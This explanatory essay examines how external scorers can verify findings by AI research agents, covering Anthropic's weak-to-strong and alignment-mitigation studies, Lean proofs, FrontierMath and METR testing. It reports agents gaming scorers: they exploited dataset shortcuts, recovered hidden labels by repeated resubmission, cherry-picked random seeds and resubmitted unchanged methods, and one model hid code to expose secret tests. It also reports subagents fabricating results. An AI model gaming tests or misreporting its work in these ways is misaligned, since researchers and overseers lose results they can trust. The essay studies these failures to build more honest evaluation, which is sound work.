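The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. It recommended accepting early drafts, while the other reviewers were much more negative, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, that recommendation was weak evidence. If 32% of papers deserve acceptance, and the reviewer recommends accepting 76% of those and 52% of the rest, a recommendation raises the probability that a paper deserves acceptance from 32% to only 41%.

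Kirgis and colleagues warn against concluding that the stricter AI reviewers had good judgement and the agents ignored it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same perfect record. The reviewers' comments are some evidence of judgement, since they overlapped with the experts' specific objections, which blind rejection would not explain. But a review that lists enough problems will include some of the right ones, as the tests with planted errors showed. Running the same reviewers on the original authors' own papers would have been a simple check on whether they could recognise good work.

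Kirgis and colleagues discuss other limits of the study. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. When the researchers repeated the tabular data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the agent worked quite differently, spending its whole budget in just over two days. It still ended up with similar faults and another set of rejections from AI reviewers.

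The agents did catch false results from their subagents. The researchers found five cases in the logs where a subagent made up or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check this work, and it caught all five before they reached the final draft. It could compare each report with the files, and once it found an error, the correction was obvious. Acting on a criticism such as "your traits are hand-picked" is much harder, because the agent has to design a better study.

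We can't tell from these results how much the criticism improved the papers, if at all, because the experts graded only the final versions and no agent worked without AI reviews for comparison. Scores given within a project are a poor substitute for that evidence. In ResearchArena, the agents also scored and revised their own work before the outside reviews. When Kimi Code revised its experiments, the score it gave them rose in 91% of rounds, by 2.2 points on average, yet 77% of its finished papers didn't match their artifacts. A better test would be to give experts the first and last drafts of each paper in random order, along with drafts from agents that had the same budget but no reviewer.

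## External scorers and what keeps them honest

If an agent misinterprets its own experiment, a model that reads the agent's account may make the same mistake. An external scorer avoids this by measuring the result again or checking the proof, without relying on the account.

How useful an external scorer is depends mostly on how often each check passes a false claim. Suppose agents make 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true. A simulated review passes 83% of the true claims and 45% of the false ones. These rates are only illustrative, because they are the rates at which The AI Scientist's reviewer passed accepted and rejected conference papers. A rerun by an outside tester passes 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. Researchers often aim for these two rates when they design an experiment.

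| Check | Real claims passed | False claims passed | Share of passed claims that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Simulated review | 166 | 360 | 32% |
| Rerun | 180 | 40 | 82% |

In terms of odds, a claim starts at 1 to 4. A pass multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})}.$$

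The ratio is 1.8 for the review (0.83/0.45) and 18 for the rerun (0.90/0.05).

More reviews by the same model may not make up the difference, because they share the same training, prompt and text. Passing five reviews would multiply a claim's odds of being real by 1.84⁵, or about 21, and raise the probability to 84%, slightly above the rerun, but only if the reviews were independent once we know whether the claim is real. If 280 of the 360 false claims that passed have no visible fault in the manuscript, further reviews can remove at most the other 80. Even if those reviews never reject a real claim, the share of real ones rises to at most 37% (166 out of 446).

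The rerun's 82% is also fragile, because it assumes the rerun doesn't repeat the original mistake. Suppose one false claim in five rests on a flaw that the tester copies, such as a leaky dataset or a badly tuned baseline, and the rerun passes these claims as often as real ones. It then passes 176 false claims instead of 40, and the share of passed claims that are real falls from 82% to 51%. The result therefore depends heavily on how well people have built the scorer.

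### Nine agents and a remote score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 that depended on an external scorer throughout. The research problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

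The weak teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a different model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The teacher labeled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the student learned from those labels.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{teacher}}}.$$

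Here *a* is accuracy on test data, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 65% of the time and the ceiling is 85% (invented figures). A student that reaches 75% then has a PGR of 0.5, and one that is no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. They posted findings to a shared forum and could download each other's code. The researchers removed the correct labels for both training and test data from the sandboxes. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which returned only a PGR score. The agents didn't need a judge to decide whose idea was better, because the score showed which methods were worth copying.

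Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. In the invented example, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 69.6% and 84.4%, with a ceiling of 85%.

No simulated review could provide comparable evidence, since a model reading about the winning method could only guess whether it worked. But the PGR of 0.97 was measured on one dataset with two small models, and Wen and colleagues found several reasons not to draw broader conclusions from it.

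### Shortcuts, seeds and stolen labels

The researchers had also built a mathematics task and a coding task, in which the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They dropped both as targets for the agents' search because the agents found ways to label the solutions without using the weak teacher or the student's own knowledge:

- In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent told the student to choose it every time.
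- In coding, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which of those models tended to be right.
- They also wrote tests for the code, ran them and read off the answers.

The experiment was supposed to measure whether a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. A high PGR obtained by running the code doesn't measure that, although running the code is a sensible way to find out whether it works.

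The researchers had tried to remove such patterns, for example by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, but none of them predicted the shortcuts that the agents found. A second test set, with problems that were harder or came from other sources, didn't expose the shortcuts because the same patterns held there. A held-out test can expose a shortcut only if it lacks the patterns that the agent exploited.

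The agents also extracted correct labels from the scorer. An agent could submit its predictions, change one, resubmit and see whether the PGR went up, which revealed the correct label for that example. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. With unlimited submissions, an agent could recover the labels of all 1,000 test examples in 1,001 submissions.

In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. They also tried limiting submissions, but this suppressed the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents just budgeted their submissions more carefully.

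Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used such hacks. Disqualifying them doesn't fully correct the 0.97, because ordinary trial and error against the test set also inflates a score.

The best test of the winning methods was to try them on new tasks. The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in coding, probably because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much weaker there.

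The gain disappeared at production scale. The researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and it improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic says this tested the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that the method had a PGR of 0.78, so nobody seems to have tried the 0.97 method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't extract good enough initial judgements from the larger model. They may be right, and one failed attempt isn't strong evidence against the agents' methods in general. Still, there is fairly good evidence of a real finding about small models on chat data, but almost none that it helps with production models.

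### The best of 100 runs

Picking the best of 20 seeds raised the invented method's score from 71% to about 73.8%, even though the method makes no difference. Research agents can do far more than 20 runs, so the table extends the calculation to more runs, keeping the standard deviation at 1.5 points.

| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
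| 1 | 0 | 71.0% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 73.3% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 74.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 75.9% |

An agent that runs a useless method 100 times should expect its best result to beat the claimed 74%. Running the winner once more would show that the gain was luck, because its expected accuracy is still 71%.

In a real search, some methods are better than others, and then the best score is partly luck and partly merit. If true quality varies with standard deviation *τ* and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the share of the winner's lead that is real is on average

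$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the methods' true quality and the scorer's error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The scores will have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The best-scoring of 100 methods will score about 5.3 points above the average but be only about 2.7 points better in reality. The search does find a better method, but the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

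Luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement in the weak-to-strong experiment. If PGR varied between equally good runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a guess), picking the best of 100 would add about 0.25, whereas the agents beat the human baseline by 0.74. But luck could easily determine which of several good methods came first.

### A test that nobody selected on

Anthropic's next study of automated researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt with many of these problems. Agents were given ten kinds of unwanted behaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception, following harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tested training methods for up to 48 hours.

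The agents tried to raise their score on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap a method had closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, whereas its ordinary average would be 60%. This made it pointless to improve on one benchmark at the expense of another. A separate check disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

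The scoring used three kinds of test:

1. The agents saw their scores on the main benchmarks but never the test examples.
2. A further benchmark stayed hidden. The instructions to the agents never mentioned it, and the operating system blocked access to its data.
3. Petri, an automated audit, put the finished model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The researchers took the leading methods on the main benchmarks and picked the one that did best on the hidden benchmark. As Chen and colleagues point out, this makes that benchmark a validation set for the choice. The researchers didn't use Petri to select anything, so it served as the real test.

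The chosen methods beat the untrained model on Petri for almost every behaviour and conversation length, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the hidden benchmark, even the method that simply ranked first on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours, a result with about a one-in-a-thousand chance (1/2¹⁰) if the methods had no effect. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over to other tests.

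The comparison with people is weaker. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, but they couldn't see a score and try again. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents' figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and they don't treat the two figures as directly comparable.

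The researchers required a short paper on each method before training began and allowed no later changes, so that the agents couldn't fit their explanations to the results. One monitor checked the code for banned data, and another compared the code with the paper. After the runs, a further monitor searched the agents' records, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

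Claude Opus 4.8 did the agents' work and also confirmed the cases of cheating, so it may have failed to recognise some tricks as cheating. The true rate could be higher than 2.4%.

The study also shows how a test can lose its independence. In a later experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its Petri score to 65%, against 72% for the released model. Here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, so it is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models.

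Chen and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about the project. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had "reliably" in the title and was not limited to well-characterised failures.

### Which signals are hardest to fool

External scorers differ a lot in what they can establish. Ding and colleagues sort the signals that a research agent can receive into eight tiers, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion at the bottom. A shorter version of the ranking looks like this:

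| Signal | What a pass establishes | How a false finding can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | The formal statement means something else |
| Executable test | The program or model did well on these cases | The cases are too few or wrong, or the agent has exploited them |
| Physical experiment | The effect appeared under these conditions | Noise, or a misread measurement |
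| Human judgement | Somebody with relevant knowledge was convinced | The person had too little time or couldn't see the fault |
| Model opinion | The claim looked plausible to a model | The model shares the author's mistake |

The order reflects how hard each signal typically is to fool. A higher signal can't necessarily replace a lower one, since a proof checker can't test whether a drug kills leukaemia cells. A careful expert can also be more reliable than a bad experiment. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. The robots had done real chemistry, but other scientists later questioned whether the measurements supported the system's identification of the compounds.

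Some of the clearest successes of AI in research have come from pairing a model that proposes solutions with a program that tests them. In FunSearch, for example, a language model writes programs, and an evaluator runs each one and keeps those that score well, without using the model's own assessment of them. This approach produced new mathematical results.

Few research agents have such a check built in. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that ran a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. Seven only re-ran their experiments mechanically, and the developers of an eighth claimed a stronger check that no outsider had confirmed. The ninth, a materials-science system called CAMEO, had an externally validated measurement inside its loop, but it dates from 2020 and doesn't use a language model.

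### Checked and unchecked proofs

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean, the most widely discussed one at the moment, rejects a proof if any step is invalid, however convincing the rest is. A valid proof that a model found on its ten-thousandth attempt is as good as one it found on the first, whereas the best of 100 noisy measurements is biased.

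On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the results without a formal proof could be wrong.

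The first corrections came a day later. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. A proof checker would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, provided the formal proof followed the written one. About 2% of the manuscripts were withdrawn or revised, but that counts only those with problems that somebody found almost at once.

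Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and worries mainly about the majority that haven't been formalised. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Publishing them matters much more for unchecked proofs than for checked ones. Suppose a model tries 3,000 problems, solves 300, and produces a wrong but convincing proof for 2% of the other 2,700. Then 54 of its 354 proofs are wrong, or 15%. If it had tried only 600 problems and solved the same 300, 6 of its 306 proofs would be wrong, or 2%. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless they know how many problems the model tried. A checker would reject all the wrong proofs, so the number of attempts wouldn't matter.

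Without a formal proof, mathematicians have to rely on weaker signals. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that the model called it a serious hallucination. This is very weak evidence, since the model could be right about the manuscript or could reject any claim of progress on a famous problem.

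### What the formal statement says

A checker tests whether a statement follows from its definitions, but it can't test whether the statement is the one people care about. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone writing it in a formal language might mistakenly define a prime as a number with no divisor larger than itself. Every positive whole number fits that definition, so the misstated conjecture has a one-line proof. The checker would accept that proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

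In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. It published both a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) concludes that the Lean code isn't a faithful translation of OpenAI's paper. One lemma in the paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean version it cites. The Lean proof therefore can't certify the paper's argument.

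This probably doesn't affect the result itself. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem has strong support, but the written explanation, which most mathematicians would read and build on, has much less.

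A formal statement is usually much easier to check than a whole proof, because the statement and its definitions may take up a page while the proof takes up hundreds. The leaderboard run by Lean takes advantage of this by having people review each problem before listing it. A program then compares submitted solutions with the approved statement and checks the proofs. This leaves little room for error when the problem is a famous theorem with standard definitions. Reviewing the statement is harder for new mathematics, where the definitions may be as unfamiliar as the result.

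### Faulty answer keys and disputed successes

Other scorers can simply be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by experts, that companies use to compare their best models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version on June 12 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

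If a third of the problems have a wrong answer in the key, a model that solves everything correctly may score only about 67%. A score of 80% on the same key would be suspicious, because the model would have to match some of the wrong answers. Comparisons between weaker models are less affected, since faulty problems lower every model's score, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Here the AI review helped correct the benchmark, even though the review is the weaker signal. It could flag suspicious problems with little effort, and people decided which flags were right. This is arguably one of the best uses for an automated reviewer, since an error in a benchmark affects every result measured with it.

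A scorer with a correct answer key can also fail to give a usable result. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half of the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

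The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three cases. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for something other than the skill being measured. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a high estimate.

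METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Because the scorer had failed, METR relied on expert judgement to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. It based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, whose model was under test.

### Conditions for an honest scorer

These failures suggest that the agent shouldn't be able to see the answers or change the scoring, which means running the scorer on a separate system. Even then, the agent might be able to work out the answers from exact scores. Reporting scores in coarse steps would help, because changing one prediction out of 1,000 usually won't move a score rounded to the nearest percentage point.

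The reported score should come from data that played no part in choosing the method. Ideally, those data should also be of a different kind from the data used to choose it, since the second test sets in the weak-to-strong study had the same shortcuts as the first.

Someone should also limit the number of submissions, or at least count them and require a higher winning score when there are more. A single run that makes no real improvement has a 5% chance of scoring more than 1.6 standard deviations above the baseline. The best of 100 such runs has the same chance of scoring more than about 3.3 standard deviations above it.

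People should audit both the scorer and the winning run by checking the answer key for errors and reading the code of the top-scoring methods, because a high score can come from an exploit.

Finally, the score has to measure what the finding claims. The PGR on the chat data directly supports the claim that the method recovers 97% of the gap on that dataset, but not the broader claim that the method helps strong models learn from weak supervision.

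Some of these requirements conflict. Outsiders can check a test for errors only if it is public, but then models may train on it. One solution is to use questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI does this with unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, so nobody can pick the best of several attempts. As of October 29, 2026, every model tested had finished training before anyone solved any of these problems, so no model could have memorised a solution. This approach works only where people can recognise a correct answer.

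### Questions without a scorer

Many research questions don't allow for a scorer like this. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) lists three conditions behind many recent successes of research agents, using the AutoResearch system as an example. The domain is bounded (the agent edits a single file), each trial is short (five minutes), and a program can calculate the objective (how well a small language model predicts text). Theoretical research often meets none of these conditions. The range of possible ideas is open-ended, nobody can calculate how novel or valuable a result is, and its importance may become clear only years later.

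Abdelmoneum and colleagues' system can check that the expected files exist and that certain parts of a paper are consistent with each other, but they are clear that it can't certify that the paper is correct or new. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues point out that a scorer can measure how well an agent's method works but can't determine which hypothesis was worth testing or what evidence would settle the question.

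Safety research has some of the hardest cases for external scorers. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each measurement slow and expensive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, is about research that people find hard to supervise at all. Irving, who proposed debate for questions of this kind, is a co-author.

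Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on completed human research projects. An agent would continue a project from its notes, code and intermediate documents, and the testers would compare its work with what the human researchers did. If the project ended after the model's training cutoff, the agent couldn't have memorised the outcome. They also want to test whether agents can combine several pieces of evidence that depend on one another, since treating them as independent makes a conclusion look much safer than it is.

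Such tests would measure how far we can trust an agent's judgement in general, much as we might judge a doctor by past diagnoses. They can't score a new finding on a question that nobody has answered. People would still have to examine the argument for that finding, and an agent with a good record could be wrong about a kind of problem that the completed projects didn't include.
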